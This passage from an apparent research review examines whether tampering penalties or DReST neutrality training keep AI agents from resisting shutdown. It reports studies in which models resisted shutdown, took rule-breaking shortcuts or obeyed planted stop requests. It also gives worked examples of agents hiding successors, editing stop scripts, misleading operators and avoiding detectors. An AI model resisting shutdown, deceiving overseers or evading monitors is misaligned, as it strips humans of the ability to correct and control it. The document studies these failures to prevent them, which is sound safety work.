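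An example shows how much the agent's choice depends on that reason. Suppose the successor adds 100 paperclips if it survives, hiding it means making 5 fewer, and a hidden successor always survives. Given a long run, hiding the successor adds 95 paperclips. Building it openly adds, on average, 100 times the chance that people leave it alone, given that they have not shut down the agent. The agent therefore prefers to hide the successor in a long run if it puts this chance below 95%. It would have to estimate the chance without ever having seen such a case.

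A neutral agent may also arrange in advance for something else to resist shutdown for it. In Thornley's example, an agent earns $1 at each of its first two steps, and a coin toss then decides what the third step is worth. If the coin lands one way, the third step is worth nothing and the agent will still be running. If it lands the other way, the third step is worth $3, but people will probably shut the agent down first. Beforehand, the agent could build a robot that fights shutdown only when the third step is worth $3.

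The agent earns $2 in a short run with or without the robot. In a long run, it expects $2.50 without the robot and $3.33 with it, because the robot makes a long run more likely to be profitable. A neutral agent builds the robot if it is free, but not if it costs $1 at the first step, because the agent would then be worse off at both lengths. Under Neutrality+ with equal weights, the agent would pay up to about $0.42 for the robot.

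This resembles the mechanical arm in the 2015 correction design, which pressed the button whenever a coin toss went badly. Thornley expects it to cause little trouble in practice. The agent has to build the robot before it knows the result, since afterwards it will allow shutdown as usual. It will also build the robot in the way that uses the fewest resources, which is likely to be visible. Developers can help by making such arrangements require more resources. But they would then be looking for particular kinds of preparation, and they could miss some.

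### What the agent takes "run length" to mean

A neutral agent may learn the wrong idea of run length, just as a penalised agent may learn too narrow an idea of tampering. A commenter on *What's hard about the shutdown problem* questions whether an AI's representation of the world would include a concept like "shutdown button". Agents built on language models have probably learned such a concept from human writing, but several versions of it would fit the same training.

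Thornley suggests defining shutdown as the moment the agent receives a particular signal. If the signal never comes, that counts as a separate run length. This allows a neutral robot to look after itself. Suppose a rubbish-collecting robot will receive the signal at step 5 whatever it does. It can cross a busy road now, with a 50% chance that a car wrecks it, or wait one step for the road to clear. Crossing is worth 2 on average and waiting is worth 3. The run length is the same either way, so the robot waits. If it had learned to count being wrecked as the end of a run, it would not give up any reward to avoid the cars.

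The same definition could fail to protect the off switch. Suppose the data-cleaning agent edits the stop script so that the signal still arrives but nothing stops. The edit doesn't change the run length if that is measured by when the signal arrives. If the agent also cares about records it cleans after the signal, then with a signal after two hours, it might clean 200 records without the edit and 499 with it. A neutral agent would then favour the edit, because it gains records at the same run length.

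An agent that had learned to be neutral about the time until it stops running would leave the script alone, since the edit would lose it a record and change only how long it ran. But it would also fail to avoid accidents that stopped it, such as being hit by traffic. Developers need the agent to treat a deliberate stop as the end of a run and an accident as part of one. In most training tasks, the shutdown signal, the agent's stopping and the end of scoring all happen at the same moment, so those tasks don't teach the difference.

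The gap is probably narrower than the one a penalty leaves. Developers can describe the end of a run fairly exactly, and can create training cases in which the signal and the stop don't occur together. But they have to think of those cases, and an agent that has learned the wrong version of neutrality will look neutral until it encounters one.

### Neutrality in unfamiliar tasks and after more training

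Neutrality also has to carry over from artificial choices to real work. The commenter who described the secret successor thinks that if developers could make a trained preference generalise that far, they could train honesty the same way and wouldn't need neutrality. The reply is that POST is simpler than honesty and easier to reward accurately. The commenter isn't convinced that POST would be simple for an AI to learn, because it requires the agent to care about situations it will almost never meet, such as one where it did something outrageous and people let it carry on.

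The theft example supports the commenter's worry. The agent steals partly because of what it expects to happen in a long run, even though stealing leaves only a 1% chance of that run occurring. Under Neutrality+, the run keeps its full weight however unlikely the agent's actions make it. The agent experiences few such runs in training, so its estimates of them may be poor.

Another commenter identifies a problem with DReST in longer tasks. Suppose an agent working on a complicated project must decide near the end whether to stop or continue for ten more steps. DReST may teach it to pick a length at random at the start and plan everything around that length, rather than stay open to either length until the decision. If somebody near the controls sometimes presses the button at random, they will spoil the plan, so the agent has a reason to get rid of them.

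Suppose a plan scores 1 if the run has the intended length and 0.5 if it doesn't. If the bystander decides the length at random, the agent averages 0.75. If the agent keeps the bystander away, which lowers its score by 0.05, it averages 0.95 and its run lengths are still evenly mixed. DReST would therefore reward the interference. A neutral agent wouldn't interfere, because for any plan it has already made, interfering lowers its score at each length. In this case the reward is at fault, and better training would make the agent interfere more reliably. The grids avoided the problem because only the agent could change the length of a run.

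Further training with an ordinary reward could also make a neutral agent stop being neutral. Suppose a long run earns 3 and a short run earns 2. The agent initially chooses each half the time, so its average reward is 2.5. By the update rule for penalties, the update on choosing the long run is 0.5 × (3 − 2.5) = +0.25, so the agent begins to prefer long runs. To prevent this, developers would have to keep using DReST, or something like it, in any later training where the agent can affect run length. None of the experiments described earlier gave a neutral agent further training of this kind.

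Capable agents might also lose their neutrality if they complete their preferences to avoid being exploited, as in the objection to POST described earlier. John Wentworth and David Lorell have argued that incomplete preferences lead agents to follow strictly dominated strategies, meaning that some alternative would be better for them whatever happens. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (Petersen, 2023) presents theorems against this claim.

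Thornley accepts that neutral agents might face a related pressure, because a series of trades could exploit the way they evaluate gambles. An agent might change its preferences to protect itself against this, and then resist shutdown. He expects agents to find such changes difficult and resource-intensive, and to make them in the way that takes the fewest resources, which people would probably notice.

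### Adding a small aversion from penalties

Thornley suggests combining neutrality with a trained aversion to resisting shutdown. A weak and patchy aversion wouldn't be enough alone, but it gives the agent a reason not to resist, so ReSIC is true in more situations. He also suggests that people could promise to stop supporting or trading with agents they catch resisting.

In the example of the misleading progress report, suppose a short run is worth 10 to the agent and a long run 40, and misleading the operator raises the chance of a long run from 50% to 90%. The agent gives up nothing by writing the report, so its expected gain is 0.4 × 30 = 12. Training with penalties may have left it with some aversion to misleading the operator, which we can measure in the same units.

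| Aversion to misleading the operator | Gain for an agent that maximises its expected total | What a neutral agent does |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | Sometimes misleads, because the options tie |
| 0.5 | 11.5 | Never misleads |
| 13 | −1 | Never misleads |

An agent without neutrality will mislead unless its aversion to misleading is more than 12. A neutral agent needs only enough aversion to break the tie, and 0.5 is enough because it makes misleading worse at both run lengths. If a long run became worth 4,000, the agent without neutrality would need an aversion of nearly 1,600, but 0.5 would still be enough for the neutral agent.

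Using both rewards may also help during training. DReST doesn't give a run more reward just because it is longer, so when the detector misses tampering, the agent would get less reinforcement for it.

Developers would have to keep the two rewards from interfering with each other. DReST tasks require the agent to choose long runs about half the time, sometimes by pressing a button that delays shutdown. If the detector counts pressing that button as tampering, the penalty will push the agent towards short runs. The penalty should therefore apply to acts such as misleading the operator or disabling the stop script, but not to choosing a longer run that the task permits.

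The combination still fails on routes to which the agent has no aversion. If the agent has learned to avoid deleting the stop script but has no aversion to misleading reports, the options in the first row still tie. An agent that has learned only to avoid the detector has no aversion to anything it expects the detector to miss. A new route that the agent can take without giving up reward therefore remains a problem, for the same reason as with penalties alone.

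A small aversion also won't stop the agent from resisting if resisting has large enough benefits that don't depend on a longer run. If closing the stop listener frees enough memory for the agent to gain 1 unit at each length, an agent with an aversion of 0.5 is still 0.5 better off closing it. In the example about evidence of power, the aversion would have to exceed 3.5 paperclips at each length to prevent the feeble attempt. An aversion to resisting shutdown also won't discourage the agent from starting a second agent unless the first has learned that doing so can be a way of resisting.

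## What shutdown tests show, and how to compare the two rewards

Only experiments can show whether a penalty, DReST or both would keep an agent from resisting shutdown in a new way. Most shutdown experiments so far have tested released models. They show how often these models carry on when told to stop, and a little about why.

### 63,000 requests to stop

Biyani and colleagues test models using recordings of agents at work. They cut a recording off partway through, insert a shutdown request, and have a model respond. The model can stop, carry on with the task, postpone the shutdown, refuse, or ask for a check that the request carries the trusted operator's signature. Carrying on, postponing and refusing all count as non-compliance.

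The researchers took 50 recordings from each of three sources. In SWE-bench Verified, agents fix bugs in real software, and in Terminal-Bench 2 they carry out tasks on a command line. SWE-chat contains real conversations between developers and coding agents. The researchers used six kinds of request, including a plain order to stop, a notice cancelling the task and a warning that the agent had nearly used up its budget. They inserted each kind at ten points in every recording and tested seven models, for a total of 63,000 tests.

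Non-compliance averaged 3.6% of tests on Terminal-Bench 2, 1.4% on SWE-chat and 0.8% on SWE-bench Verified. Qwen 3.8 27B, an open-weights model, failed to comply in 0.9% of tests on SWE-bench Verified but 11.7% on Terminal-Bench 2. On SWE-chat, it failed to comply with 18.2% of plain orders to stop, while four of the other models complied with every request.

The signature check made a large difference. In a smaller set of runs, the same requests arrived as plain text, and the models could not tell who had sent them. In another test, the researchers hid a shutdown request in a file or database result that the model read during its task. A model should ignore such a request, because anyone could have put it there. The table gives the results for Terminal-Bench 2.

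| Model | Non-compliance with signature check | Non-compliance without it | Planted requests obeyed, out of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 |

The models that complied most readily with genuine requests also tended to obey planted ones, so a model can get a good compliance score by obeying anybody. A model that is directly penalised for ignoring stop requests may therefore learn to obey forged ones too.

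### Why the models carried on

Biyani and colleagues had another AI model label the reasons the models gave for not complying. On Terminal-Bench 2, 38.6% of the non-compliant responses described the request as suspicious, and 22.0% put the task first. Most of the responses that described the request as suspicious came from Qwen, which seldom used the signature check. On SWE-bench Verified, about half of the non-compliant responses gave no reason, and 14.4% said the work was nearly finished.

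Doubt about the sender can't explain every failure, since 60.8% of the non-compliant responses on SWE-chat came after the check had confirmed the signature. In one case, Kimi verified a scheduled shutdown and then postponed it because it had finished a fix but not submitted it. It also treated a budget warning as a reason to hurry. Other failures look more like mistakes than resistance. In 18.5% of the non-compliant responses on SWE-chat, the model agreed to stop but chose the action for postponing.

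The inequality describes unfinished work as a motive, since an agent rewarded only for finishing a job has more to gain from continuing as the end approaches. The timing of the failures gives mixed support for this. On SWE-bench Verified, non-compliance rose from 0.3% near the start of a recording to 1.2% near the end. On Terminal-Bench 2, it peaked at 4.5% around the middle and then fell to 1.9%, partly because Qwen became less suspicious of later requests. Also, the reason an agent gives for its behaviour may not be what caused it.

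The test starts when a shutdown request arrives. As Biyani and colleagues point out, an agent that manipulated its operator into never asking would count as fully compliant. We therefore can't tell from their results whether a model would prevent the request, by misleading its operator or in some other way.

A neutral agent might also do badly on this test, because the model stops only if it chooses to. An agent that satisfies POST has no preference between stopping now and stopping later, so it might do either. Neutrality is meant to keep an agent from interfering with a switch that works without its cooperation. Developers who also want the agent to obey a written request would have to train that separately.

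### The dispute over the maths problems

Higher rates come from the maths test described earlier, in which a model learns that requesting its next problem will shut it down. Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2026) ran more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models in *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*. According to Thorstad, the three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of trials when they were not instructed to allow it.

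An instruction to allow shutdown, placed in the user's message, reduced resistance to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 67% when the instruction added that shutdown should go ahead even if it interrupted the task, and to 2% when the instruction took priority over all others. Schlatter and colleagues were surprised that models obeyed the instruction less often in the system prompt, which usually holds a developer's standing instructions, than in the user's message. The highest rate of resistance in any condition with an explicit instruction was 97%.

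Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda suspected that the instructions were ambiguous, and ran the DeepMind test mentioned earlier, where clearer instructions removed the resistance. Thorstad reports that resistance stayed at zero when the models were told that a more capable system would replace them. If they had been resisting mainly to survive, this should have made them resist more.

Thorstad doubts that these results are much evidence about catastrophic cases, because the experiment used one task, involved no serious harm, and found persistent resistance mainly in Grok 4. The last reason holds only when the models were instructed to allow shutdown. Without that instruction, GPT-5 and o3 also resisted most of the time.

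The success of the clearer instructions is good evidence against a general survival drive. But the inequality can hold without one, because an agent may resist shutdown only to finish its task. The instructions may have worked by making it clear that allowing shutdown was part of the task. This is encouraging for operators, who can easily write such instructions, but it doesn't show that a model would apply them to ways of avoiding shutdown that the wording doesn't bring to mind, such as leaving bad news out of a report.

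### Changing what a shortcut gains

In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) varied the incentives more directly. They gave ten models seven office-style computing tasks, each with an official procedure and a shortcut that usually broke the rules. In three tasks, the shortcut interfered with a maintenance pause, a cost-control shutdown or the planned closure of the agent's machine. In the other four, the agent could, for example, take another team's budget.

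The models took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs, or 5.1%, and two Gemini models accounted for about two-thirds of those cases. They took it in 4 of 210 runs when the official procedure worked. When the researchers blocked the procedure so that only the shortcut could complete the task, they took it in 37 of 210, an increase of 15.7 percentage points. In another comparison, where the rules always permitted the shortcut, making it useless for the task lowered its use by 7.6 points. Telling the models that success was critical made no difference.

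This fits the inequality fairly well, because blocking the official procedure increases the shortcut's advantage over the agent's best alternative, while stronger wording may not. But many models still failed the task rather than take the shortcut. For example, when the official procedure couldn't close a budget gap, GPT-5.5 reported the gap and left the task incomplete.

The blocked condition both removes the agent's honest route and gives it a working way round the block. In a small follow-up on the Gemini models, a reminder of the policy cut shortcuts from 13 of 18 runs to 4 of 18, and so did an approved way to report the problem. A comparison of the two rewards should therefore include tasks in which the agent can report that it is stuck. Otherwise, the comparison may overstate how often agents resist in ordinary use.

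### No direct comparison yet

None of these studies tests either reward. Developers disclose little about how they train models to accept shutdown, so outsiders can't tell whether Fable 5's good results with the signature check come from penalties, examples, written principles or something else. The models also differ in size, training data and general ability.

No published experiment appears to have trained some copies of an agent with a tampering penalty and others with DReST, then compared them on new routes.

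In Balogh's simulation, a learner often switched off its supervisor when proposing a harmful action would end its run. When the supervisor instead carried out the right action for the learner and let the run continue, the probability that the learner would switch it off rounded to zero. But this learner kept proposing harmful actions, because the supervisor acted correctly in its place. The simulated world was tiny, and neither version used DReST.

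Two older studies compare penalties for side effects in a small grid where the agent can disable its off switch. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018), some penalties compared the agent's situation with what would have happened if it had done nothing. Of these, the ones that penalised only lost abilities let the agent disable the switch, and the ones that penalised any change did not. *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019) explains that penalising only losses fails here because avoiding shutdown doesn't reduce what the agent can achieve.

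Penalties that measure change from the starting state kept the agent from disabling the switch in the 2018 study, but in the 2019 study one such penalty did so only when its weight was above 1. A poor result for one penalty may therefore be weak evidence about penalties in general.

In another version of their study, Cullen and colleagues use a better baseline for DReST, comparing four DReST-trained language models with copies fine-tuned on a conventional reward. The DReST models gave something up to influence shutdown 5 to 20 percentage points less often. When influencing it would gain them little, the difference was 17 to 27 points. This comparison answers the objection that any fine-tuning might have had the same effect, but it doesn't include models trained with a penalty for tampering.

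### An experiment with four arms

A direct comparison would start with four copies of one model and train each with a different reward:

- **Ordinary reward:** the agent earns its task score.
- **Direct penalty:** it earns its task score minus a charge for detected tampering.
- **DReST:** its task score depends on how often it has already chosen the same run length, as in the formula given earlier.
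- **Both:** it earns the DReST reward minus the same charge for tampering.

All four copies should get the same tasks, the same permitted ways to ask for more time, and the same opportunities to tamper. Otherwise, a difference between them could come from what they had practised. The penalty should not apply to permitted requests for time. Researchers should put equal effort into choosing the size of the penalty and the value of λ, using only routes from training. Each arm needs several training runs, because chance differences early in training can lead to different policies.

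DReST divides the task score by the best possible score for that run length and also discounts the reward for overused lengths. If the DReST arm does better, a small extra experiment with the division but no discount would show whether the discount was responsible.

The operator's switch should work without the agent's cooperation so that the main test measures interference rather than obedience. Researchers can test obedience separately with signed, unsigned and planted requests.

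They should then sort the routes into families by mechanism. One family could cover changes to the stop mechanism, another the creation of copies or successors, a third influence over the operator, and a fourth keeping resources such as a server lease. The penalty would apply to two families in training, and the other two would appear only in testing. Repeating the experiment with the families swapped would show whether the result depends on which ones the penalty covered. Testing only on new examples from a penalised family wouldn't be enough, because Chen and colleagues' successes on hidden tests involved familiar mechanisms in new settings.

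In the tests, researchers should vary three quantities separately.

In the earlier example, the agent gives up some score to influence shutdown. A long run scored 40 if the agent left shutdown alone and 36 if it influenced it, and the expected gain from influencing it was 33.2 − 25 = 8.2. Suppose we raise the gain from continuing by changing those two scores to 400 and 396. The expected gain from influencing shutdown becomes 357.2 − 205 = 152.2, so an agent that maximises its expected score has a much stronger reason to resist. A neutral agent has no more reason than before, because influencing shutdown still loses it 2 in a short run and 4 in a long one.

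**Effect of resisting on the score.** The tests should include some ways of resisting shutdown that lower the score at each run length, some that leave it unchanged, and some that raise it slightly. The last kind is realistic. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) points out that an agent might benefit from removing the shutdown button if it finds another use for the button's physical or computing resources.

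Researchers can tell the agent how likely the monitor is to notice a given route. They should keep the route's effect on shutdown the same as they vary this likelihood, because if detection also led people to stop the agent, even an agent that had never been penalised would prefer the less visible route.

### What to measure

Measuring task performance requires both the usefulness score and the total score across all runs, because only the total would show the loss that Thorstad expects from neutrality.

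False stops include obeying a planted request, abandoning a job that nobody has cancelled, and avoiding harmless work near the switch, such as the server restart. Researchers should count short runs separately, since DReST trains the agent to choose some of them.

The main measure of resistance is how often the agent accepts a lower score at each run length to change when it stops. Researchers should record both what the agent does over repeated attempts and which option it rates most likely, because the earlier DReST results looked much better when judged only by the most likely option. People who know every way the agent can influence shutdown should label the outcomes, because the training detector would miss the cases that matter most.

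The test also needs situations in which the ordinary agent resists fairly often. Researchers would need about 4,700 independent trials per arm to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the resistance rate from 1% to 0.5% at the usual 5% significance level, but only about 80 per arm for a fall from 40% to 20%. Most of the models in Biyani and colleagues' main test failed too rarely for an easy comparison. Rates would probably be higher on tasks where the official procedure is blocked, and in models not previously trained to accept shutdown.

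### What each account predicts

Suppose the penalty for detected tampering is 10, and a held-out route removes a 0.5 chance of shutdown but lowers the agent's score by 1 at every run length. The table compares two agents in this case. One has learned to weigh the penalty against its expected gain, and the other has learned neutrality from DReST alone.

| Value of continuing | Chance of detection | Expected gain for the agent that weighs the penalty | Change at each run length for the neutral agent |
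|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | −5 | −1 |
| 10 | 10% | 3 | −1 |
| 40 | 90% | 10 | −1 |
| 40 | 10% | 18 | −1 |

The agent that weighs the penalty resists in every row except the top one. So under a narrow penalty, resistance should rise with the gain from continuing and fall as detection becomes more likely. Under learned neutrality, the agent should leave the switch alone in every row, regardless of the gain or the chance of detection.

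Agents could learn other lessons from the same training. The next table gives the behaviour expected from each lesson on held-out routes.

| What the agent has learned | Effect of a larger gain | Effect of more detection | Effect of a higher cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| To stay on when it helps the task | More resistance | None | Less resistance |
| To avoid the detector | More resistance | Less resistance | Less resistance |
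| To avoid only the penalised families | More resistance | None | Less resistance |
| A broad aversion to tampering | None until the gain outweighs the aversion | None | Less resistance, if any remains |
| Neutrality | None | None | No resistance once the cost is above zero |
| To choose at random when shutdown comes up | None | None | None |

The first and third rows look alike on held-out routes but would differ on the penalised families. The last row matters because an agent that chooses at random, like a neutral agent, ignores the gain and the chance of detection. When resisting leaves the agent worse off, a random agent would still resist about half the time, while a neutral agent would stop.

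If the penalised agent resists as rarely on the held-out families as on the practised ones, even as the gain from resisting rises, the penalty has worked well and the agent has probably learned a broad aversion. DReST has failed to teach neutrality if resistance in its arm rises with the gain. Cullen and colleagues' latest results suggest some dependence on the gain, since DReST made more difference when the model gained little by influencing shutdown. The ranges overlap between the two tests, however, and the conventionally trained models may also have behaved differently in each.

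Tests in which an agent can resist shutdown without giving anything up would show whether adding the tampering penalty to DReST helps. An agent trained only with DReST should sometimes resist in these tests, while one trained with both rewards should not if its aversion to tampering extends to the held-out family of routes. If the two agents resist equally often, the penalty's effect has not extended to that family.

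After the first round of tests, researchers could train all four copies further on ordinary tasks and test them again. Developers often keep training a model to add new skills, so a reward whose effect doesn't last through further training would be of limited use.
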